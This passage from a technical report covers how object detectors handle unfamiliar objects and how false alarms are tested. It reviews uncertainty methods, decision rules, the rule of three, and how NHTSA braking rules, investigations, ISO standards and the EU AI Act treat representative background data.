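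Neither experiment quite tested the problem the group had described, in which a detector with a background class meets unfamiliar objects such as snowmen and parasols. The road-sign test used unfamiliar classes but had no background class. The detection tests had one, but their test patches came from the same collections as the training patches, so most of them probably showed familiar kinds of background.

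### The corrigendum

The group tested whether introspection leads to better decisions by using the classifiers to choose between "stop" and "go". Under their expected-penalty rule, the robot goes only if the probability of an obstacle is below *S*/(*S* + *M*), where *S* is the penalty for a needless stop and *M* the penalty for hitting an obstacle. The group set *S* to 1 and varied *M* from 1 to 10 million. In the original paper, support vector machines incurred enormous penalties at high values of *M*, and the group concluded that classifiers which average over boundaries would cause fewer catastrophic accidents.

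They later found that part of this result came from a fault in the program that converted the support vector machines' raw scores into probabilities. The program could not produce values between about 0.000001 and 0.0025, and it moved some scores from this range to below 0.000001. Suppose *M* is 100,000, so the robot stops for any score above about 0.00001. It should stop for a pedestrian whose correct score is 0.001, but if the fault moves that score below 0.000001, the robot drives on and incurs a penalty of 100,000. Stopping for all 16,000 background patches in the pedestrian test would incur a total penalty of only 16,000.

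After correcting the fault, Grimmett and colleagues withdrew their conclusion about decisions. The non-linear support vector machine improved most, and the linear Gaussian process made some catastrophic decisions on the car images. Only the random forest consistently avoided such errors on all three datasets, and only because it was uncertain about everything. They still found the Gaussian processes slightly more introspective, but wrote that the differences "do not seem to make a tangible difference in decision making".

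The corrigendum also compared two hypothetical classifiers that were each wrong 25% of the time. One was equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence, and the other made errors only when it was uncertain. The second classifier's total cost was no higher than the first's at any value of *M*. Introspection can therefore help in principle, but the real classifiers tested were not introspective enough to benefit.

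The Oxford tests were also far too small to check whether a score of one in a million is accurate. When *M* is very high, whether the robot stops depends on scores that small.

### Running the detector several times

The corrigendum left deep networks for later work. Averaging exactly over all plausible settings of a deep network takes too much computation, but dropout can approximate the average. During training, dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step. Developers normally disable it after training. In dropout sampling, they leave it on and run each image through the network several times, so each run uses a slightly different network.

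Miller and colleagues first applied this to object detection, using the SSD detector. Their program groups boxes from different runs if they overlap by at least 0.95, averages the class scores within each group, and discards the group if the entropy of the averaged scores is too high. They tested it on 30,000 computer-generated images of 1,000 indoor scenes, which included 100 kinds of object that the detector had not been trained to recognize.

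| Method | F1 on known objects | Unknown objects labelled as known |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| Ordinary SSD with an entropy limit | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| Dropout, 10 runs, strict limit | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| Dropout, 42 runs, limit set for the best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

At the same F1 score, dropout sampling more than halved the errors on unknown objects. An entropy limit on a single run, without dropout, achieved over half of that reduction. The last row shows that dropout can also find more known objects, but at the setting with the best F1 it made 75% more errors on unknown objects than the ordinary detector. Developers therefore have to choose how much to favor finding known objects over avoiding errors on unknown ones.

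In one image from the campus robot, the ordinary detector labelled a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times. Dropout sampling removed all four errors and kept one of the two correct detections of people. An entropy limit without dropout removed both correct detections and kept two of the refrigerator errors.

Each run took 0.05 seconds, so ten runs took half a second. At walking pace, the delivery robot would travel about 70 centimetres in that time. Miller's group pointed out that repeating only the layers after the first dropout layer would save much of this computation.

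Han and colleagues later compared dropout sampling with other methods on Faster R-CNN, using 20 kinds of unknown object:

| Method | Unknown objects labelled as known | Wilderness impact |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15,118 | 18.4% |
| Same, with the threshold raised from 0.05 to 0.1 | 11,941 | 18.8% |
| Dropout sampling | 12,868 | 17.0% |
| OpenDet (their own method) | 11,286 | 15.0% |

Dropout sampling reduced the number of errors by 15%, but a small increase in the threshold reduced it more. Dropout sampling did better only on wilderness impact, which is measured on the more confident detections. Both gains are much smaller than those on the computer-generated scenes.

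### Comparing a detection with known objects

Another approach is to check whether a detection's raw scores look like those of a typical known object. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, proposed a method called GMM-Det, which works in three steps:

1. During training, an extra penalty pulls the raw scores of each class towards a fixed point. For a class such as "horse", this point has a high score for horse and equally low scores for all other classes.
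2. After training, the program describes the raw scores of correctly detected objects in each class with a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several bell-shaped distributions.
3. At work, it calculates how probable a new detection's raw scores are under each mixture, and rejects the detection if all the values are too low.

In the simplified detector, a pedestrian's raw score is 4*x*, which has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. A parasol at *x* = 5 has a raw score of 20, three standard deviations above that mean. The detector would ordinarily be almost certain that the parasol is a pedestrian, but a check against typical pedestrian scores would flag it as unusual. If the detector rejected everything more than three standard deviations from the pedestrian mean, it would lose only 0.3% of pedestrians but still accept half of all parasols. To reject 95% of parasols, it would have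 to reject about 18% of pedestrians.

GMM-Det's results show the same trade-off. The next table gives the share of correct detections that Faster R-CNN kept when the limit was strict enough to reject 95% of the errors on unknown objects. "Ensemble" means five separately trained detectors, with the better of two uncertainty measures.

| Test images | Confidence | Entropy | Ensemble | GMM-Det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
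| PASCAL VOC | 47.2% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| COCO | 57.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% | 69.5% |
| Humanoid robot | 30.5% | 33.3% | 33.0% | 54.7% |

GMM-Det was clearly the best of these methods, and it added only about 3 milliseconds to the 36 that Faster R-CNN takes per image, while the ensemble took 208 milliseconds. But it still discarded 30% of the correct detections on PASCAL VOC and 45% on the robot's images. The delivery robot couldn't ignore the detections GMM-Det rejects, since many of them would be real people, but it could use them as a signal to slow down.

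Developers also need to choose a limit without knowing what the unknown objects will be. Miller's group recommended using images from the robot's workplace or, if there are none, known objects that the detector assigns to the wrong known class. A pedestrian-only detector can't make that error, so the delivery robot's developers would need real examples from the street of things that aren't pedestrians.

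### Scores from inside the network

Known objects also tend to activate a network's last hidden layer more strongly than other inputs. The negative-aware norm, which *Beyond Known Objects* applied to detection in 2026, divides the total activation by the number of active units:

norm = (sum of the absolute values of all units) / (number of units with a positive value).

If a layer of four units outputs 4, 0, 2 and 0, the total is 6 and two units are active, so the norm is 3. If it outputs 2, 2, 1 and 1, the total is still 6 but all four units are active, so the norm is 1.5.

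The norm separates unknown objects from plain background better than confidence does: the distance between the two distributions is 0.195 with the norm and 0.126 with confidence. It separates known objects from background less well (0.366, compared with 0.530 for confidence), and it is also high for small fragments and boxes at the edge of the image. The researchers therefore trained a small random forest to combine the norm with the confidence and with the size and position of the box. This raised the distance between unknown objects and background to 0.538. Training took about a minute and used about 400 images in which people had labelled both known and unknown objects.

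On the group's new test set, the combined method, NAN-SPOT, labelled 308 unknown objects as known ones, compared with 881 for the next best method. The norm probably contributed little to this reduction. When the researchers replaced the random forest with a small neural network, the count was again 308, which suggests that it depends mainly on the ordinary confidence threshold. The norm did help the method find more unknown objects, raising recall on them from 37.4% to 39.2%. This is useful for a robot that must notice every obstacle, but less so for a pedestrian detector that should ignore bins.

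Open-vocabulary detectors allow a simpler check. *NegAS* (2026) describes a method that compares each region with the names of the known classes and with "negative labels". Adding a single negative label, the word "object", beat the baseline. For the delivery robot, a parasol might match "object" better than "pedestrian", but a mannequin might still match "pedestrian" better.

### Unfamiliar objects that look familiar

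All these methods work best if unfamiliar objects produce unusual scores or features. OpenDet, for example, packs the features of each known class closely together, which leaves more space to count as "unknown". Han's group based this on a "consensus" that unknown objects usually fall where known ones are rare. But a mannequin in a winter coat may fall among the pedestrians. Its raw scores and features are then typical of a pedestrian, and all plausible boundaries put it on the pedestrian side.

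Grimmett and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2016. They asked how anyone can guarantee that unseen classes will lie far from the training data, and answered, "In truth, we cannot." What counts as far depends on the classifier's own measure of similarity. Their non-linear Gaussian process uses

similarity = e^(−*d*² / (2*l*²)),

where *d* is the distance between two inputs and *l* is a length that training chooses. The parasol lies 3 units from the average pedestrian. With *l* = 1 their similarity is 0.01, so the classifier has little reason to treat the parasol as a pedestrian. With *l* = 3 it is 0.61, and the classifier treats them as close relatives. Training chooses the *l* that suits pedestrians, hedges and bins, and this need not be the one that would expose a parasol.

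A real pedestrian, such as someone in a carnival costume, can also be far from the training data. A detector that is uncertain about everything unusual will be uncertain about this person too. It should be, because it cannot distinguish such a person from a new kind of statue.

### What the benchmarks count

Tests of these methods need unknown unknowns, but some of the "unknown" objects in a test may be known unknowns that appeared unlabelled in the training images. Miller and colleagues noted in 2021 that common benchmarks don't separate the two. The distinction matters because a detector needs better training if it wrongly reports a bin it has trained on, but may need new negatives if it wrongly reports a snowman it has never seen. Including known unknowns in the test may also make detectors look better prepared for new objects than they are.

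Miller's group therefore chose some labelled classes to serve as unknown and deleted every training image that contained one. For PASCAL VOC, they kept 15 classes as known and used the other five as unknown. They could not do this for the humanoid robot's images. Those detectors had trained on all of COCO, and the unknown objects included wallets and pencil cases, which probably appear unlabelled in COCO photographs. The test closest to a working robot therefore probably still has unknown objects in its training images, the flaw the group wanted to remove.

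Missing labels in test images cause a different problem, because a detection of an unlabelled unknown object can't count as an error on an unknown object. For *Beyond Known Objects*, researchers relabelled an existing test set, raising the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853 in nearly the same number of images. The errors counted for one older detector then rose from 1,343 to 4,131.

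Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, made a more basic objection, that nobody has defined "unknown object". A car is an object, but it is unclear whether its tyres and mirrors are objects too. Without an answer, an evaluator can't say which unknown objects a detector should have found. They distinguished three tasks:

- Find the known objects without mistaking unknown ones for them.
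- Find the known objects and also every unknown object of any kind.
- Find the known objects and also unknown ones from the same broad group, such as new species of animal.

The objection from Hosoya and colleagues applies to the second task. The delivery robot's pedestrian detector performs the first, which is well defined because reporting a parasol as a person is an error whether or not the parasol's handle counts as a separate object. For the first task, they criticised the measures instead. Wilderness impact and the number of unknown objects labelled as known each evaluate a detector at a single threshold, and methods rank differently at different thresholds.

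Three specialised methods and a very simple one were tested on the third task. The simple method divides an ordinary detector's highest class score by its second highest and reports "unknown" if the ratio is low. The table gives average precision on unknown objects for OpenDet, which was the best specialised method in every case, and for the simple method with the better of two ordinary detectors.

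| Objects | OpenDet | Ordinary detector with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Vehicles | 14.4 | 18.7 |
| Birds | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Traffic signs | 9.9 | 4.4 |

The ordinary detectors scored highest on animals and vehicles and close to the best on birds. Every method did badly on traffic signs, although OpenDet reached 51.8 on the 230 kinds of sign it was trained on. The Oxford classifiers had shown high uncertainty on most unseen signs, but they were trained on only two kinds and classified cropped pictures. In Hosoya's test, detectors had to find unseen signs in street scenes and distinguish them from many known ones, which is closer to a robot's task.

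### Predicting errors from the place

A robot that repeats a route can also estimate its detector's reliability from past performance. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, thought classifiers' uncertainty estimates were often wrong, so they treated the detector as a black box and recorded how well it had performed at each location. They used a laser-based detector to provide the correct answers while building this record, but the car didn't need the laser afterwards.

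If *k* of *n* past outcomes at a location were correct, the method models the detector's success rate there with a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. Suppose the robot asks a person to take over when the success rate is more likely than not to be below 60%. At a place the robot has never visited, the method treats all success rates as equally likely, so the chance that the rate is below 60% is itself 60%, and the robot asks for help. After one correct detection, that chance falls to 36%, and the robot continues alone. If nine out of ten detections at a café were parasols labelled as people, the chance that the rate is below 60% is 99.9%.

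This method can catch confident errors because it never uses the detector's confidence. At one location, a bicycle rack always caused false detections, and the record correctly predicted poor performance there. However, the method only works where the robot has already made the error or done badly for some other reason.

The group drove a route in Milton Keynes eight times over six months, covering 60 km, and tested two versions. One used all past results from nearby, and the other used only those from images that looked similar to the current one, so that results from a sunny day did not count at dusk. The table's error rates follow from the group's published percentages. An image counts as wrong if it contains at least one false positive or false negative.

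| Detector | Past results used | Images in which the car drove itself | Wrong images among these | Wrong images overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | All nearby | 7% | 21% | 43% |
| Support vector machine | Similar appearance | 41% | 30% | 43% |
| Neural network | All nearby | 17% | 41% | 51% |
| Neural network | Similar appearance | 33% | 43% | 51% |

The records helped the older detector more than the neural network. The car with the neural network handed two thirds of the images to a person, yet it had an error in 43% of the rest. Gurău and colleagues suspected that the neural network found some pedestrians the laser missed, so the true error rates may be lower.

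With one setting, the car switched between driving itself and requesting help about once a metre. The group cited research in which drivers needed up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to steady the car, so no driver could keep up with these switches. The location-only version can flag difficult stretches before the trip starts, so a person can prepare or the robot can take another street.

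### What a robot can do with doubt

With only "stop" and "go" to choose from, a robot gains little from doubt about a parasol. If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, it stops for any score above 0.01, so lowering the parasol's score from almost 1 to 0.5 changes nothing. Doubt becomes useful when the robot has a cheaper third option, such as slowing down to look again. Let *A* be the cost of this option, and assume that the second look always gives the right answer. The robot should then

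- go if *p* < *A*/*M*,
- stop if *p* > 1 − *A*/*S*,
- look again for any value in between.

With *S* = 1, *M* = 99 and *A* = 0.1, the robot looks again when a score is between 0.001 and 0.9. A parasol that scores 0.5 now leads to a second look, which carries a tenth of the penalty of a needless stop. The robot still stops for a parasol that scores 0.99 and still endangers a pedestrian who scores 0.0005, so looking again helps only with errors where the detector is uncertain. The range also includes the hedge that scored 0.1 in an earlier example, so a robot that applied this rule to every region would slow down almost everywhere.

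A second look from the same position adds little, because the next image is nearly identical. The robot should move sideways or come closer, or use a second sensor. A delivery robot usually has time to do this, but a car about to brake in an emergency doesn't.

Asking a person works for slow robots too, if the questions are rare enough. If the delivery robot has 5,000 encounters a day and is uncertain about 1% of them, it asks 50 questions a day. A fleet of 100 robots asks 5,000, which takes about 28 hours of human work at 20 seconds per question. Halving the number of uncertain cases saves 14 hours a day, but this is only an improvement if the detector hasn't become confident about its errors.

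## How to test whether the negatives are representative

Even after adding negatives, retraining on site and flagging uncertain detections, the delivery robot's developers may still not know how often the robot will stop for something that isn't a person. Developers usually estimate this by setting aside a random part of their labelled images before training and counting the errors on them. This test can't show whether the negatives are representative, because the test and training negatives come from the same collection of photographs.

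### What a random held-out test measures

The simplified detector, which measures only how tall and narrow a shape is, classifies 2.3% of held-out hedges, bins and parked cars as people. On a street where one non-object in ten is a closed parasol, the rate rises to about 12% of non-objects. A held-out set ten times larger would estimate the 2.3% more precisely but would still contain no parasols. The held-out test averages the detector's errors over the training negatives, *b*(*x*), while the robot's errors depend on the non-objects on its route, *d*(*x*).

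A random split can overestimate how well a network handles even familiar objects. If the photographs are frames from a video, the same wheelie bin can appear in both the training and the test images, and a network can pass by memorising that bin. Open-set benchmarks add unfamiliar objects, but researchers pick these from photo collections, so the results don't measure how often a robot would meet such objects on a particular route.

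### Holding out whole streets, seasons and cameras

A better test splits the data by place. If the developers photographed six streets, they can train on five, count the false positives on the sixth, and repeat until each street has been the test street once. Suppose a random split gives 0.02 false positives per image and the held-out streets give an average of 0.10. The difference roughly measures how much the detector relied on having seen each street before.

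The average can hide large differences between streets. Five streets at 0.02 and one at 0.50 also average 0.10. The developers would want to know what is on the street at 0.50 before sending the robot there.

The same method works for seasons and cameras. The developers could train on summer images and test on winter ones, or train on images from a car and test on images from the knee-high robot. They should change only one thing at a time, whereas the Central Oxford comparison changed both route and season.

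Thousands of images from six streets are still a sample of only six streets. If the developers photographed all six in one summer, the test also can't show how the detector handles winter objects such as snowmen. Once the developers add negatives to fix errors they found on a held-out street, that street has become part of the training data, and they need a new one for the next test.

They can also compare the two backgrounds directly by training a second classifier to distinguish training negatives from pedestrian-free patches that the robot recorded on its route, with equal numbers of each. An ideal classifier's odds that a patch came from the route equal *d*(*x*) / *b*(*x*), the factor by which the detector's odds are wrong. The patches with the highest odds show what the negatives lack. But this classifier may pick up differences in lens or exposure that don't affect the pedestrian detector,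 so high odds justify inspecting the patches but don't prove there is a problem.

### Recordings from the route

The most direct test is to run the finished detector on recordings from the intended workplace, at the threshold the robot will use. Recordings without pedestrians need no labels, like Rowley's photographs without faces, but for this test they must not be used in training.

Streets without people differ from busy ones in other ways, though. At five in the morning there are no prams or café parasols on the pavement, so the developers also need recordings from busy hours. To count false positives in these, a person needs to check only the regions that the detector reported, which takes far less time than labelling every pedestrian. This check can't reveal missed pedestrians, so the developers also have to measure recall at the same threshold on images with labelled people.

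Testers should count each false alarm as one event, however many frames it lasts, and report the rate per hour or per kilometre. The hourly rate is the natural measure of how much trouble the errors cause. The rate per kilometre is often better for judging the negatives, because a robot that waits at a crossing for an hour sees hardly any new background.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot drives for 100 hours without a false alarm. The true rate could still be well above zero. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *N* hours is

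e^(−λ*N*).

The chance of a clean record is 5% when λ*N* = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were above 3/*N*, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. This makes 3/*N* the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 100 clean hours, the limit is 0.03 false alarms per hour. A robot that works 8 hours a day drives 2,920 hours a year, so 100 clean hours are still consistent with up to about 88 false alarms a year.

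| Clean hours | Time for one robot at 8 hours a day | Upper limit on false alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 days | 88 |
| 1,000 | 125 days | 8.8 |
| 2,920 | 1 year | 3 |
| 8,760 | 3 years | 1 |

Ten robots could collect the 8,760 hours in about 110 days. The limit rises to about 4.7/*N* if one false alarm occurs in *N* hours, and to about 6.3/*N* if two occur. One false alarm in 100 hours therefore puts the limit at about 139 a year.

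The calculation assumes that the hours are independent, and on a pavement they often aren't. If a café puts out its parasol only on some days, and the robot passes it ten times on each of those days, the independent unit is the day. Twelve days (96 hours) without a false alarm are compatible with parasols on up to 22% of days. That is 81 days a year, and ten false alarms on each would make about 800 a year instead of 88.

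The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a hundred error-free hours in July don't put a limit on the error rate in December. Retraining changes the detector, so the count of error-free hours starts again from zero.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Suppose the true rate is 88 a year and none of the developers' changes improves it. Each new version then has a 5% chance of a clean 100-hour test. If they test 14 versions, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes, even though it is no better than the others. The developers should therefore fix the number of hours in advance and report every test.

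### A steel plate and a gap between parked cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't braked enough. A false positive makes the car brake for nothing in moving traffic. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a rule known as FMVSS 127, which requires AEB on new cars and other vehicles up to 4,536 kg. It includes two tests for false activations, set out in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*:

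- A steel plate, of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks, lies flat in the car's path. It is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick.
- Two stationary dummy cars stand side by side with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels, and the car drives through the gap.

In both tests the car travels at 80 km/h in daylight, with and without some braking by the driver. The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking, which is a slowdown of about 9 km/h every second. Testers don't run them in rain or fog, under bridges or overhead signs, or when the car is heading towards or away from a low sun.

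In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA says it chose the plate and gap tests because they represent "known vulnerabilities in previous technologies", and it wanted to stop those errors from returning. It does not present the tests as a measure of how often a car will brake for nothing. It accepted that they do not cover all real situations and wrote that testing every one would be impossible. Two industry groups objected that passing would be a poor indicator of false activations on real roads. NHTSA replied that this was no reason to have no tests. Porsche suggested using the United Nations tests, which include curves and turns. NHTSA agreed that these conditions are realistic but did not add them.

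The industry groups were right about what a pass shows, but NHTSA was still right to keep the tests. The two tests each check what this report calls a known unknown. Each approach lasts about five seconds, so running both tests once with driver braking and once without takes about 20 seconds. The rule of three can't be used to get a rate from those 20 seconds, because a test track with one steel plate isn't a sample of ordinary roads. Manufacturers also know the test objects years in advance and can include them in development.

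The false-activation tests do stop manufacturers from passing the rest of FMVSS 127 simply by making the system brake at the slightest evidence. The rule also requires cars to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian warned that braking earlier in some of the tests would cause more false activations. According to NHTSA, manufacturers currently limit false positives mainly by making their systems less responsive at higher speeds. There is a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and the two objects on the test track limit only the false positives.

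As an alternative, NHTSA considered requiring cars to record data whenever AEB reduced their speed by more than 20 km/h, which would have come closer to counting false alarms on real roads. Bosch objected that the recorded data can't show whether the system's decision was reasonable. Volkswagen added that judging the decision would usually require camera images, which most current vehicles can't store. NHTSA left the requirement out, but expects to be able to demand any data manufacturers already collect.

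As of early December 2026, manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers have an extra year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years. The proposal is still open to comment, although NHTSA titled its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency cited cars' difficulties at high speed and in low light, and it asked for data on false-positive braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that a safety group called the delay unnecessary. A court challenge to the rule is also on hold, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

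### What investigations of unwarranted braking found

Drivers have reported unwarranted braking to NHTSA for years. The agency's investigations start with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to a more detailed engineering analysis. The table draws on NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024).

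| Vehicles and model years | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports with a crash | Latest step in these documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks, 2017–22 | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–19 | 156,376 | 264 | 2 | Engineering analysis, December 2024 |

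None of these documents establishes that unrepresentative negatives caused the braking, or identifies any other definite cause. They do contain some clues.

The Tesla reports concern cruise control and related driver assistance, which NHTSA distinguished from AEB. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data was also consistent with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A detector trained with too few road shadows among its negatives could behave like this, and radar might have prevented the slowdowns, but the investigation didn't test either idea. NHTSA closed the case because the danger appeared low, and said it had not concluded that there was no defect.

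The trucks offer a more useful comparison because three versions of one AEB system had similar failure rates, while a different system on the same models and model years had a significantly lower claim rate. If both groups of trucks drove on similar roads, something about the first system probably caused its higher claim rate. NHTSA said the system "may inaccurately identify an object", which could mean a fault in the sensor, the detector or the braking decision. FMVSS 127 wouldn't cover these trucks because they are too heavy. A separate rule for heavy trucks was still only a proposal in July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*.

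The 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 model's rate was unremarkable. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or said it was normal. A fault that depends on a particular shadow or parked car would be hard to reproduce at a dealership, but so would an intermittent electrical fault.

Honda has gone furthest in naming a cause. A NHTSA document reproduced in autoevolution's *NHTSA Upgrades Probe Into Inadvertent AEB Allegations* lists 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord and 47 crashes that may be related. In *Product Update*, a July 2026 message to dealers, Honda's recall manager, Erik Blank (2026), attributed unexpected deceleration in some of these cars to "software programming issues". Honda says the update changes when the system slows the car, or by how much. This is the manufacturer's explanation, not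 an official finding, and it is as consistent with a changed braking threshold as with a retrained detector.

Reports are also a poor substitute for a count of false alarms per kilometre. NHTSA noticed that complaints about Teslas coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so the number of complaints partly reflects publicity. Most drivers whose car brakes briefly and harmlessly probably never report it.

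Even so, manufacturers can't find such errors by testing alone. If each of the 250,000 trucks had driven 100,000 kilometres, the 347 reports would amount to one per 72 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a new system does better, a manufacturer would need about 216 million kilometres without a reportable event. Only vehicles already on the road drive that far, so the manufacturer has to keep counting reports after the sale.

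### What standards and law ask of the data

Besides the track tests and the data recorders, NHTSA considered asking manufacturers to document how they had dealt with false activations during development. One of the standards it had in mind was ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design can't cope with the situation, as when a car brakes for a shadow. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and is meant to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. A snowman that the developers never thought of is an unknown scenario. Developers look for such scenarios partly by driving and watching for surprises, but the rule of three limits what they can conclude from a drive without any.

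NHTSA dropped the documentation requirement in favour of the track tests, although it thought following such a process in good faith probably makes cars safer. Mitsubishi had objected that nobody can predict every false-positive scenario, while Volkswagen considered the development process the most effective place to prevent false positives.

ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, addresses AI in vehicles more directly. It treats a dataset as a part of the vehicle that needs its own safety requirements, checks against those requirements, and maintenance after the vehicle goes on sale. Both documents cover series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so they don't cover a pavement robot or a robot that injects starfish, though developers of either could borrow the methods. Both are voluntary and have no application date. Neither document's published scope mentions background examples.

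Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for systems it classes as high-risk to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The Oxford group used the same two words in 2013 to describe what detectors assume about their negatives. Developers must also look for gaps in their data and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Testing on held-out streets is one way to meet that last requirement.

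Ordinary cars have their own EU safety rules and aren't directly subject to Article 10, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles. Whether the article covers a delivery robot depends on which product law governs the robot and whether that law requires an outside body to check it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

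Article 10 mentions the people a system is meant for, but not negatives or background. Its wording is broad enough to include negatives, since rejecting bins and parasols is part of a pedestrian detector's purpose. But a developer could describe in detail the ages, clothing and skin tones of the pedestrians in the training set and never describe what else was in the pictures. To check the negatives, an assessor should ask for the rate of false alarms per hour on streets that supplied no training images, and how many hours of testing that rate is based on.
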